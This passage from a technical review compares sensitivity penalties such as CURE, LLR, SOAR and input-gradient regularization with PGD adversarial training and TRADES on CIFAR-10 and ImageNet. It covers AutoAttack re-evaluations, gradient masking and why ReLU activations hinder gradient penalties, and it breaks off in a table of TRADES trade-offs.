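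## How do the penalties score on CIFAR-10 under the same attacks?

LLR did best on CIFAR-10 among the penalties tested here under AutoAttack or a similarly strong attack. Its 2019 network scored about as high as the published TRADES network. CURE scored five to six points below PGD adversarial training, and JARN and SOAR lost most of the robust accuracy reported in their papers. These comparisons also depend on the baseline, because improvements in training raised the scores of adversarially trained networks by as much as the methods differ. All attacks below use ε = 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

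### CURE against published scores

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested CURE in 2018 with PGD-20. They used ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers and ten times the basic width. Their results, in percent:

| Architecture | Test images | Ordinary training | CURE | PGD adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Clean | 94.9 | 81.2 | 79.4 |
| ResNet-18 | PGD-20 | 0.0 | 36.3 | 43.7 |
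| WideResNet-28-10 | Clean | 94.6 | 83.1 | 87.3 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | PGD-20 | 0.0 | 41.4 | 45.8 |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the CURE networks themselves but took the adversarial training figures from Mądry and colleagues. CURE was 7.4 points behind adversarial training on the small network and 4.4 points behind on the large one. The objective was not the only difference between the two groups' networks, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used CURE to fine-tune a conventionally trained network for 20 epochs, while Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked images from the start. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that CURE may have scored lower because adversarial training controls effects that a second-order penalty misses, or because they chose poor values for the penalty's weight and step size.

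Two further tests showed no sign of gradient masking. Raising the number of PGD steps to 100 lowered the large network's robust accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone, left it at 44.5%. If the gradients had been masked, SPSA should have lowered accuracy more than PGD did.

### LLR against retrained baselines

Qin and colleagues avoided most of the mismatch by retraining the competing methods themselves. They gave all of them the same architecture and a similar learning-rate schedule, and tested them with three attacks:

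- **FGSM-20** takes 20 steps of size ε/10 along the sign of the gradient, so it is a form of PGD-20 despite its name.
- **Untargeted** raises the highest wrong logit relative to the correct one, for 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points.
- **Multi-Targeted** does the same for every wrong class in turn. An image counts as robust only if all these attempts fail.

The table gives their results for WideResNet-40-8, in percent.

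| Training | Activation | Clean | FGSM-20 | Untargeted | Multi-Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | ReLU | 85.58 | 56.32 | 52.34 | 46.89 |
| PGD adversarial training | softplus | 85.27 | 57.94 | 55.26 | 49.79 |
| TRADES | ReLU | 86.25 | 53.38 | 51.76 | 50.84 |
| TRADES | softplus | 88.11 | 53.03 | 51.65 | 50.53 |
| CURE | softplus | 84.45 | 49.41 | 47.69 | 45.51 |
| LLR | softplus | 86.28 | 56.44 | 54.95 | 52.81 |

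The ranking depends on the attack. Adversarial training with softplus leads under FGSM-20 and, narrowly, under the Untargeted attack. Under Multi-Targeted it drops another 5.5 points, while LLR drops 2.1 and TRADES 1.1, which puts LLR first and adversarial training behind TRADES. In this study, the weaker attacks therefore overestimated robustness most for adversarial training. Qin and colleagues suspect that adversarial training itself causes some gradient masking.

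Replacing ReLU with softplus raised adversarial training's accuracy under Multi-Targeted by 2.9 points and lowered that of TRADES by 0.3. LLR with softplus leads adversarial training by 3.0 points when both use softplus, but by 5.9 when adversarial training uses ReLU. The study has no ReLU version of LLR or CURE, so it can't show how much softplus contributed to either penalty's accuracy.

The training recipe mattered even more. On the slightly smaller WideResNet-28-8, the retrained networks ranked in the same order: LLR 51.13%, TRADES 49.48%, adversarial training 48.79% and CURE 45.43%. The originally published networks scored only 44.54% for adversarial training and 37.57% for CURE under the same attack. Qin and colleagues credit the improvement largely to the learning-rate schedule. Their retrained CURE network beat the published adversarially trained one but was still 3.4 points behind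 the retrained one.

LLR's lead over TRADES is less secure. The TRADES network that Zhang and colleagues published, a WideResNet-34-10, scored 52.58% under Multi-Targeted, only 0.2 points below LLR and about two points above either retrained version. Its clean accuracy was 84.91%, compared with 88.11% for the softplus version. A larger β raises a TRADES network's robust accuracy and lowers its clean accuracy, so the retrained versions may have given more weight to clean accuracy.

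Qin and colleagues also trained a WideResNet-28-8 with only the γ term of LLR, which penalizes the error of the linear prediction but not the slope. This model reached 49.38% under the Multi-Targeted attack, compared with 51.13% for the full penalty. The linearity term alone did about as well on CIFAR-10 as the retrained TRADES and adversarial training.

### The AutoAttack re-evaluation

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the networks from these papers and on a network trained with JARN, the method from *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2020). JARN trains a second network to tell Jacobians from real images, and trains the classifier to produce Jacobians that the second network classifies as real images, rather than shrinking the Jacobian. The reported scores below come from each paper's own attack. All figures are in percent except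 the last column, which is in percentage points.

| Training | Architecture | Clean | Reported | AutoAttack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES (ε = 0.031) | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92 | 56.43 | 53.08 | −3.35 |
| LLR | WideResNet-40-8 | 86.28 | 52.81 | 52.84 | +0.03 |
| PGD adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 | −3.00 |
| CURE | WideResNet-28-10 | 83.11 | 41.4 | 38.50 | −2.90 |
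| CURE | ResNet-18 | 80.41 | 36.3 | 33.70 | −2.60 |
| JARN | WideResNet-34-10 | 93.79 | 15.5 | 0.26 | −15.24 |

LLR was the only network in the study whose reported score AutoAttack did not lower, because the original test was very thorough. It used 20 starting points for each of nine wrong classes, which makes 180 runs of 200 steps per image, far more than AutoAttack uses. LLR and TRADES differ by 0.24 points, which is too little to rank them, especially as TRADES was tested with a slightly smaller perturbation.

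CURE's score fell by about as much as those of TRADES and adversarial training, so its relative position hardly changed under a common attack. The large CURE network is 5.5 points behind the network of Mądry and colleagues, compared with 4.4 points in the original paper. The scores under each individual attack explain why CURE's score fell modestly while JARN's fell sharply.

| Training | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack |
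|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR | 55.70 | 52.85 | 53.28 | 60.01 |
| CURE, WideResNet-28-10 | 41.72 | 38.50 | 38.97 | 47.69 |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.65 | 33.70 | 34.08 | 43.46 |
| JARN | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 |

LLR and CURE show the same pattern as the adversarially trained networks. The three gradient-based attacks agree to within about three points, and Square Attack is clearly weaker. For CURE, APGD on cross-entropy gives almost exactly the score in the original paper, and the targeted DLR attack accounts for the entire drop below that score. This suggests that the original test was somewhat weak, and there is no symptom of gradient masking.

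Even the simplest of these attacks, PGD on cross-entropy with 100 steps and five restarts, reduced JARN's accuracy to 1.9%. Accuracy under the gradient-free Square Attack was 71.43%, so JARN's gradients were very useful for finding adversarial examples, not masked. The reported 15.5% most likely came from an attack that was too weak, though part of the difference may come from retraining, since Croce and Hein had to train this network themselves with JARN's original code. The result is little evidence about penalties on the Jacobian's Frobenius norm, because JARN changes what the Jacobian looks like without directly limiting its size.

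RobustBench lists the CURE network with 83.11% clean and 38.50% robust accuracy as a ResNet-18, which appears to be a mistake. Croce and Hein list the same figures under WideResNet-28-10, and they are consistent with the 83.1% clean accuracy and 41.4% PGD accuracy that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported for that architecture. The ResNet-18 version scored 33.70%, so using the leaderboard to compare small networks would overstate CURE's robust accuracy by 4.8 points.

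The 44.04% in the adversarial training row reflects the training recipe of 2017, and other PGD-trained networks scored higher in the same evaluation. A ResNet-50 that Engstrom and colleagues trained reached 49.25%, and a WideResNet-34-20 from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reached 53.42%. Rice and colleagues also used PGD adversarial training but stopped before the network began to overfit. LLR leads the older network by almost nine points, but it has no lead over this well-trained, though larger, one.

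It is less certain that other researchers can reproduce the results of CURE and LLR. Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) report in *SOAR* that they could not reproduce CURE's scores with either the public code or their own, and that Yang and colleagues had failed to reproduce LLR. Qin and colleagues, however, got better results from CURE than its inventors did. The failed reproductions do not affect the AutoAttack scores, because Croce and Hein tested the original authors' networks.

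### SOAR and a gradient penalty on a small network

Ma and colleagues derived their own penalty, SOAR, from the second-order Taylor expansion. They collect the gradient g and the Hessian H in one matrix,

M = [ H, g ; gᵀ, 1 ]

so that the predicted rise in the loss becomes a single quadratic expression:

gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ = ½ [δ; 1]ᵀ M [δ; 1] − ½

Finding its maximum under a per-pixel limit is NP-hard. They therefore let δ range over the smallest Euclidean ball that contains all the allowed perturbations, which has radius √d·ε for d input values. This leads to the penalty

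½(dε² + 1) · ‖Mz‖₂

where z is a random, normally distributed vector. A difference between two gradients approximates the part of Mz that involves the Hessian, much as in CURE.

Ma and colleagues present the average of this penalty as an upper bound, up to a constant, on the worst case of the quadratic approximation. The proof treats the average of ‖Mz‖₂ as equal to the Frobenius norm of M, but the average is lower, by about a fifth when M has rank one, so the bound can fail. Searching the whole Euclidean ball, which is larger than the region within the per-pixel limit, has the opposite effect and overestimates the worst case. After training, PGD raised the loss to 20.15 within the ball but only to 7.0 within the per-pixel limit.

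The first version of SOAR computed the derivatives at the clean image, which caused severe gradient masking. The network kept 89.24% accuracy under PGD-20, but only 2.86% on adversarial examples transferred from an undefended network. Its average probability for the top class was 99.99%, so training had lowered the penalty only by making the network nearly certain of its predictions, as with the rescaled logistic classifier.

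Ma and colleagues then moved the whole calculation to a nearby point, reached by a random displacement and one gradient step. The final version of SOAR therefore combines a penalty with a mild form of adversarial training. They also tested FOAR, which uses the first-order penalty ε‖g‖₁, also computed at an image attacked with one gradient step. SOAR did not work on networks with batch normalization, a common layer that rescales activations, so they removed batch normalization from the ResNet-10 used for every method. The table gives the average of three training runs, in percent.

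| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 80.64 | 42.86 | 41.57 | 38.99 | 39.68 | 47.84 |
| TRADES | 75.61 | 45.38 | 44.69 | 40.27 | 40.64 | 46.16 |
| FOAR | 65.84 | 32.28 | 31.15 | 27.56 | 27.92 | 35.92 |
| SOAR | 87.95 | 56.06 | 53.40 | 18.25 | 20.22 | 35.94 |

Ma and colleagues ran the four parts of AutoAttack separately, so each method's lowest score is an upper limit on its combined score. SOAR scores far higher than every other method under PGD-20. Using 1,000 steps lowers its score only to 54.69%, and 50 random restarts of PGD-20 lower it only to 54.20%. Switching from cross-entropy to the targeted DLR loss lowers it to 18.25%, less than half the score of adversarial training.

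Some gradient masking evidently remained in SOAR. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers SOAR's accuracy by over 17 points more than APGD on cross-entropy does, but it is weaker than this APGD attack on the other three networks. SOAR's average probability for the top class was still 97.71%, compared with 70.33% for adversarial training. Such high confidence weakens cross-entropy gradients but not the DLR loss. A black-box attack must be strong to rule out masking, and an earlier check with SimBA, which also reads only the output scores, missed it. SimBA left SOAR at 68.57% accuracy, which made SOAR look like the most robust of the networks.

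Ma and colleagues offer three explanations: SOAR may have overfitted to attacks based on cross-entropy, it may rely partly on masking, or the second-order approximation may be too inaccurate at this distance. In support of the third, they note that SOAR is more robust at a smaller ε. Its lowest score at 4/255 is 52.64%, but adversarial training reaches 60.11%. They also argue that masking cannot explain all of SOAR's robustness, because SimBA and Square Attack, which need no gradients, do not reduce its accuracy to zero. Against Euclidean perturbations of length 1.74, however, SOAR's accuracy fell from 56.89% under PGD-100 to 0.97% under targeted APGD.

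FOAR's PGD score is much lower than SOAR's but more trustworthy, because accuracy falls by less than five points between PGD-20 and the strongest attack, and Square Attack is weaker than the gradient-based attacks. FOAR's robust accuracy is at most 27.56%, more than 11 points below adversarial training, and its clean accuracy is almost 15 points lower. This is a poor result for a gradient penalty, but it comes from a single small architecture. The networks also use ReLU, which may hold back a gradient penalty more than it holds back adversarial training.

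### Penalizing differences between random points

Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, penalize sensitivity without computing input gradients or searching for an attack. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random perturbation ρ that moves every pixel value by either +ε or −ε.
2. Run the network on x + ρ and x − ρ.
3. Penalize the squared difference between the two outputs.
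4. Penalize changes in the network's ReLU units between the two points.

In the fourth and last step, if a unit receives input a at one point and b at the other, the penalty is |tanh(8a) − tanh(8b)|. The penalty is large when the unit is clearly on at one point and clearly off at the other. A ReLU network is linear wherever no unit switches, so this step discourages bends in the function, while the third step discourages steep slopes.

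The two terms give much higher robust accuracy together than alone. On a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, the output term alone gave 34.74% clean accuracy and 20.11% under PGD. The switching term alone gave 90.24% and 24.87%. With both, the network reached 69.95% clean accuracy and 40.54% under PGD. A slightly extended version of AutoAttack again lowered robust accuracy only modestly, to 36.90%.

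That is 3.2 points higher than the ResNet-18 version of CURE, but clean accuracy is about ten points lower. Adversarial training does better on both measures at this network size. A PreActResNet-18 from Wong and colleagues' *Fast is better than free* (2020) had 83.34% clean accuracy and 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, although its training attack took only one step. Jin and Rinard acknowledge that their method has a basic limitation because random perturbations measure how stable a network is on average, while an attacker looks for the worst case.

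RobustBench lists manifold regularization with only 1.35% robust accuracy. That entry has a clean accuracy of 90.84%, so it must be a different network from the one with 69.95% clean accuracy, and the 1.35% does not apply to that network. The entry also has a different title, *Manifold Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, and is dated March 2020, which suggests that it comes from an earlier version of the paper.

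Jin and Rinard also trained a very small network with two convolutional layers. Software proved that no allowed perturbation changes the network's answer on 21.04% of the test images, a result that no stronger attack can overturn. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2019), by Kai Xiao and colleagues, used the same architecture but trained on PGD examples, and reached 20.27%. The penalty thus matched adversarial training on proven robustness, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 36.66% compared with 40.45%.

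## How do they compare on ImageNet, and why does the activation function matter?

In 2024, an input-gradient penalty came within five points of PGD adversarial training's robust accuracy on ImageNet, measured with AutoAttack on a transformer with smooth activation functions. The same penalty failed almost completely on a ResNet-50 with ReLU, but replacing ReLU with a smooth function closed most of the gap. Two ImageNet tests of penalties from 2019 predate AutoAttack, and neither establishes how the methods rank. All attacks below use ε = 4/255 unless stated otherwise.

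### The 2019 results

Qin and colleagues trained ResNet-152, a 152-layer network, with LLR and compared it with two baselines they retrained, plain PGD adversarial training and a version with added layers that filter noise out of the network's internal features. The results, in percent, are for the same Untargeted attack they used in their CIFAR-10 experiments.

| Training | Search steps per image in training | Clean | Untargeted |
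|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 30 | 69.20 | 39.70 |
| The same with denoising layers | 30 | 69.70 | 38.90 |
| LLR | 2 | 72.70 | 47.00 |

LLR led plain adversarial training by 7.3 points in robust accuracy and 3.5 in clean accuracy. Qin and colleagues tested only the first 1,000 test images, so each robust accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, too small to explain the 7.3-point lead. Most of that lead depended on the slope term. A network trained to reduce only the error of the linear prediction reached 41.30% robust accuracy, so the slope term added 5.7 points on ImageNet, compared with less than two on CIFAR-10.

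The ImageNet results don't include the Multi-Targeted attack, the strongest in the CIFAR-10 tests, because it would have had to go through 1,000 classes for every image, which can take several days even on 50 GPUs. An attack towards one randomly chosen wrong class succeeded on at most 0.5% of images for all three networks, too rarely to separate them. On CIFAR-10, switching from the Untargeted to the Multi-Targeted attack lowered robust accuracy by about two points for LLR and more than five for adversarial training. If ImageNet behaves the same way, LLR's real robust accuracy is below 47% but its lead is larger than 7.3 points. This is a guess based on another dataset. Gradient masking also remains possible, because all the attacks on the ImageNet networks used gradients.

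Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNet-50 with ReLU and their finite-difference penalty. They attacked 1,000 random images with PGD and three attacks known to get around masked gradients, one of which, the Boundary attack, uses no gradients at all. For each image they kept the smallest perturbation that any of the four found. Their ImageNet figures are for top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the true class is among the network's five highest scores. In percent:

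| Penalty weight λ | Clean, top-5 | ε = 2/255, top-5 | ε = 8/255, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (undefended) | 93.06 | 9.79 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 92.34 | 29.44 | 2.47 |
| 1 | 89.74 | 47.21 | 4.07 |

The penalty clearly made the network more robust to small perturbations. How it compares with adversarial training is unknown, because Finlay and Oberman lacked the resources to train an adversarial baseline on ImageNet. Top-1 accuracy, which RobustBench uses, would be lower than these figures, and they did not report accuracy at 4/255. They also penalized the gradient's Euclidean norm, which is better suited to attacks with a Euclidean limit than to those with a per-pixel limit. They used varied attacks, which makes masking less likely than in the LLR test, but neither study used AutoAttack, so their scores cannot be compared directly with leaderboard entries.

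### The 2024 result on a Swin Transformer

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran the comparison with AutoAttack and a strong baseline. They used Swin-B, the base size of the Swin Transformer. This vision transformer splits an image into patches and exchanges information between them within small windows, which shift from one layer to the next. It uses the activation function GeLU, which is similar to ReLU but smooth.

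All their Swin networks started from a conventionally trained checkpoint and then trained for 100 epochs. The recipe, which Liu, Dong and colleagues had published in 2023 for adversarial training, combines strong data augmentation with averaging of the weights over time. The adversarial baseline used PGD-3 with steps of about 2.7/255. For the penalty, they added the L1 norm of the input gradient to the loss, as described earlier, and never attacked a training image. The results in percent:

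| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 |
| L1 input-gradient penalty | 77.78 | 51.58 |
| PGD-3 adversarial training | 77.20 | 56.12 |

The penalty reached 92% of the baseline's robust accuracy, a gap of 4.5 points that shrinks at smaller ε. It had slightly higher clean accuracy and used about five-eighths of the compute per batch. The baseline is fair because its robust accuracy is almost identical to the 56.16% scored by the adversarially trained Swin-B that Liu and colleagues had released.

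The pretrained start may have helped the penalty more than it helped adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used pretrained weights to save computing time, and they cite results for adversarial training in which pretraining did not change the overall conclusions. They did not train a penalized Swin-B from scratch, so their results don't show whether the penalty needs a network that already classifies well.

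Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tested the penalty on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using a PreActResNet-18. With the penalty, the network reached 39.60% robust and 77.74% clean accuracy, against 42.05% and 69.81% with PGD-3 adversarial training. The gap in robust accuracy is under three points, but this PGD-3 baseline is weak. The PreActResNet-18 that Wong and colleagues trained with a one-step attack has higher robust and clean accuracy than the one trained with the penalty. The penalty still had higher robust accuracy than CURE and manifold regularization at this network size.

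### Replacing ReLU in a ResNet-50

Earlier gradient penalties had never come this close to adversarial training on ImageNet, although they used nearly the same objective. Finlay and Oberman, among others, had already pointed out that ReLU networks are not smooth, but nobody had measured how much this matters for a gradient penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured it on ResNet-50, which takes less compute to train than a transformer.

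They took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced every ReLU with GeLU or SiLU. SiLU multiplies its input by a sigmoid, a curve that rises gradually from 0 to 1, and GeLU multiplies it by a similar curve taken from the normal distribution. Both functions are close to ReLU for large inputs but bend gradually around zero. The replacement reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they fine-tuned the altered networks for three epochs. They gave the original ReLU network the same fine-tuning with the same random seed. They then trained one copy of each with the penalty and another with PGD-3, for 50 epochs each, and kept the batch-normalization statistics fixed throughout so that these could not influence the result. In percent:

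| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack | PGD-3, clean | PGD-3, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU or SiLU raised robust accuracy by more than 23 points for the penalized network and by one or two points for the adversarially trained one. The gap between them fell from 24.8 points to 2.6 with GeLU and 2.8 with SiLU. With either smooth function, the penalized network also had about one point more clean accuracy.

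This is good evidence that the activation function made the difference, because little else changed between the rows. However, the ReLU network's clean accuracy of 16.94% means that training broke down, so 6.82% is not the best that a gradient penalty can do on a ReLU network. The comparison used a single penalty weight, and a smaller one would probably have preserved more clean accuracy. Finlay and Oberman's ReLU network kept almost 90% top-5 accuracy under a milder penalty.

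Adversarial training can also score higher with this architecture. A ResNet-50 with ReLU that Salman and colleagues released in 2020 has 63.99% clean accuracy and 34.96% under AutoAttack, above every network in the table. The small gap between the penalty and adversarial training has therefore been shown only for this short recipe, and a longer one might widen it.

### Why double backpropagation fails with ReLU

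Each unit in a ReLU network is either on or off for a given image. As long as no unit switches, the logits are a linear function of the pixels, and their Jacobian is a product of matrices:

J = Wₙ Dₙ₋₁ Wₙ₋₁ ⋯ D₁ W₁

The W's are the layers' weights. Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The biases, the constants each layer adds to its units' inputs, don't appear in the product and affect J only by changing which units are on.

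Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, showed that penalizing the Jacobian of a ReLU network's logits gives the weights a usable derivative, because J changes smoothly with the W's while the D's stay fixed. The penalty's derivative with respect to every bias, however, is zero almost everywhere. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a ReLU network that reads another model's internal activations. A penalty on the loss gradient, Jᵀ(p − y), can give the biases a nonzero derivative because they also affect the predicted probabilities p, but it still gives training no information about what happens when a unit switches.

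A single ReLU unit shows the problem. Let its output be max(0, wx + b) with w = 2, x = 1 and b = −1.9. Then wx + b = 0.1, so the unit is on, its slope with respect to x is 2, and a penalty on the squared slope equals 4. A tiny change in b leaves the slope at 2, so the derivative of the penalty with respect to b is zero. Yet lowering b by slightly more than 0.1 would switch the unit off and remove the whole penalty.

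With softplus in place of ReLU, the slope is 2 times the sigmoid of 0.1, or 1.05, and the penalty is 1.10. The penalty's derivative with respect to b is about 1.05, so gradient descent can reduce the penalty by lowering b. Lowering b by 0.1 reduces the penalty from 1.10 to 1.00, as expected from the derivative.

Switching the ReLU unit off would not make it safe either. If b is −2.02, the unit's input is −0.02 and the penalty is zero. Raising x by 0.01 brings the input to zero, and beyond that the output rises with a slope of 2. The attacks in this section can change each pixel by up to 4/255, or about 0.016, so they can pass that point. A smooth unit with an input this close to zero still has a slope of about 1 at the clean image, which the penalty can reduce.

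Etmann considers the jumps a minor problem in practice because training averages the penalty over a batch of images, and the average of many small jumps at different places is nearly smooth. He demonstrates this with a small ReLU network fitted to a sine curve. The collapse of the ReLU ResNet-50 suggests that averaging isn't always enough, and the single unit shows a possible reason. For a thousand images with slightly different values of x, lowering b switches the unit off for a few images at a time, so the average penalty falls almost steadily. But the derivative that double backpropagation computes is still exactly zero for each image, so the average derivative is also zero and leaves out the effect of the jumps.

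Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues give a similar explanation in general terms. A small gradient descent step is expected to lower the objective because of Taylor's theorem. The theorem may not hold when the penalized gradient is discontinuous, so training is not guaranteed to reduce the penalty.

Finite differences partly avoid the problem, since a step of finite length can cross the jumps. Finlay and Oberman compared the two ways of computing the penalty on CIFAR-10, using ReLU networks and the same four attacks at ε = 8/255. Double backpropagation gave 19.63% robust accuracy and 87.38% clean accuracy, while finite differences with a step of 0.1 gave 41.31% and 90.98%. PGD adversarial training had much higher robust accuracy, at 53.98%, but lower clean accuracy, at 83.67%. A gradient penalty can therefore work to some extent on a ReLU network if it is computed using more than a single point.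 However, the finite step also discourages curvature, and we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement comes from that and how much from the better training signal.

Smoother activation functions do not always make adversarially trained networks more robust. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks with TRADES and two other forms of adversarial training, varying the activation function's largest second derivative, which measures how sharply it bends. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when this value was between 4 and 10, and it fell on both sides of that range. The value is 0.5 for the standard SiLU and about 0.8 for GeLU, both far below that range, so a sharper function might have improved the adversarially trained ResNet-50s further. Yu and colleagues did not test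 gradient penalties, which may well have a different optimum because their training signal depends on second derivatives.

### The optimizer and the warm-up

Without the adaptive optimizer and low warm-up learning rate mentioned earlier, accuracy collapsed even in networks with smooth activations at the penalty weights needed to compete with adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues think this may be another reason earlier attempts failed, though their evidence is less systematic than in the activation test.

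The difficulty comes from the size of the gradients. The average L1 norm of the input gradient is 3,892 for a conventionally trained Swin-B and 37 for an adversarially trained one, so training from a conventional checkpoint must shrink the norm about a hundredfold. At full weight, the penalty on the initial network would be above 70, while the cross-entropy of a network that guesses at random among 1,000 classes is 6.9. The first updates would almost exclusively reduce the penalty and could destroy what the network had learned.

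They used AdamW, an adaptive optimizer that divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large its recent gradients have been, so a gradient a hundred times larger no longer produces a step a hundred times larger. They also raised the penalty's weight linearly over the first five epochs and halved the adversarial recipe's main learning rate, from 0.00125 to 0.000625. The warm-up began at 0.00001, ten times the starting rate in the adversarial recipe. Changing only the loss function in an existing training script could therefore give a much worse result than the published one.

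### Is the robustness genuine?

SOAR's high PGD score on CIFAR-10 came largely from masked gradients, so a method that deliberately shrinks gradients needs more than one attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the penalized Swin-B in several ways:

| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 51.58 |
| PGD-100 | 54 |
| PGD-100, transferred from the adversarially trained Swin-B | 63.59 |
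| PGD-100, following the gradient itself instead of its sign | 65 |

An extended version of AutoAttack, which adds untargeted runs of FAB and of APGD with the DLR loss, succeeded on only 0.08% more of the images. Doubling the iterations of the gradient-based attacks from 100 to 200 added 0.02%. Under PGD-100, accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as ε increased, as it should if the attack has useful gradients.

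These results show none of the symptoms of masking. The transferred attack, which has no access to the network's gradients, is weaker than the direct one. Accuracy is only about 2.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-100, even though AutoAttack includes the DLR loss and Square Attack, which exposed SOAR. For comparison, Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained Swin-B loses about three points between PGD-10 and AutoAttack. An attack designed for this penalty could still find more adversarial examples, but the 4.5-point gap is unlikely to hide a collapse like SOAR's.

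Measurements of how linear the loss is around the images support the same conclusion. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the linearity measure on which ELLE is based. They took two random perturbations within the allowed region and a random point on the line between them, then compared the loss at that point with a linear interpolation of the losses at the two ends. The average squared error was 0.00355 for the conventionally trained Swin-B, 0.0000186 for the penalized one and 0.0000082 for the adversarially trained one. The penalty reduced the error about 190-fold without comparing two points, but the error was still more than twice that of the adversarially trained model.

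Random perturbations can miss the directions that matter to an attacker, so they also followed the loss from clean images towards images attacked with PGD-5. At the clean images, the two robust networks both have an average Euclidean gradient norm of 0.31, and their largest curvature is also similar, averaging 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. A short distance along the attack direction, the penalized network's curvature rises much faster than the adversarially trained network's, and its gradient and loss end up higher.

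Most of the remaining gap probably exists because the penalty acts only at the clean images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalized network overfits to these images, which would also explain why measurements taken on them look so good.

They also compared the penalty with single-step FGSM training, which uses the same first-order approximation but trains on the attacked image. On Swin-B, FGSM training led to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks. At epoch 57, the network had 52% accuracy under FGSM and 9.78% under PGD-100. Even its best PGD-10 accuracy, reached just before the collapse, was 0.8 points below the penalized network's. The penalized network showed no such collapse in 100 epochs.

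### Aligning the gradient with image edges

Robust networks also differ from ordinary ones in where their gradients are large. In both robust Swin networks, the gradient is strongest along the edges of objects, with a correlation of about 0.56 between gradient size and edge strength on a logarithmic scale. In the ordinary network, the correlation is −0.45. To test whether this pattern contributes to robustness, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align the gradient of a class's logit with a map of the image's edges, without penalizing the gradient's size. The network reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack and 76.80% on clean images.

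That is more than 60% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, achieved by constraining only the gradient's direction. But the result depends on the exact form of the objective. Training did not converge when the loss gradient was aligned instead. It did converge when only the absolute values of the logit gradient were aligned, but the network gained no robustness because it could match the edge map with a gradient whose sign flips rapidly from pixel to pixel.

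### Work since 2024

No one seems to have independently replicated the ImageNet result so far. Newer penalties have mostly been tested on smaller images and against weaker attacks. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalizes the largest row norm of the Jacobian, which belongs to the most sensitive output. This improved a WideResNet-16-10's clean accuracy and its accuracy under FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. *Spectral Regularization as a Safety-Critical Inductive Bias* penalizes only the high-frequency part of the input gradient, which changes rapidly between neighbouring pixels. It reports more than doubling a ResNet-18's robustness to PGD on CIFAR-10. PGD scores alone are weak evidence of how either penalty would rank under AutoAttack.

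*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the inner attack with a penalty and reports a less favourable result on MNIST. Multi-step adversarial training did better at every per-pixel ε tested, by 35 points at ε = 0.15. That ε is almost ten times 4/255, so the result is more relevant to the limits of local approximations than to the ImageNet comparison.

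*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adversarially trained a ViT-B/16, a plain vision transformer, from scratch with an extra regularizer. The network reached 73.77% clean accuracy and 50.24% under AutoAttack, both lower than the penalized Swin-B of 2024. The two networks differ in architecture and pretraining, which heavily affect adversarial training's scores on ImageNet, so this comparison doesn't show that the penalty works better than adversarial training. A direct test would train the same ViT-B/16 from scratch with the gradient penalty.

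## What happens to clean accuracy, and to the gap at larger perturbations?

On ImageNet, the input-gradient penalty lowers clean accuracy about as much as PGD adversarial training does. Its robust accuracy is lower than that of PGD training, and the gap grows with the size of the attack, from 0.4 points at ε = 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255. Increasing the penalty weight closes only a small part of this gap. Several older comparisons are harder to interpret because the methods had very different clean accuracies.

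### Why one figure is not enough

Every method compared here has a setting that trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. Sensitivity regularizers have a penalty weight, TRADES has β, and any method that searches within an allowed region has the training ε. Each trained network is therefore one point on a curve of clean against robust accuracy, and it may look more robust than another only because its setting gives up more clean accuracy.

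Zhang and colleagues traced the curve for TRADES with ten values of β on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Seven of them, in percent:

| β | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
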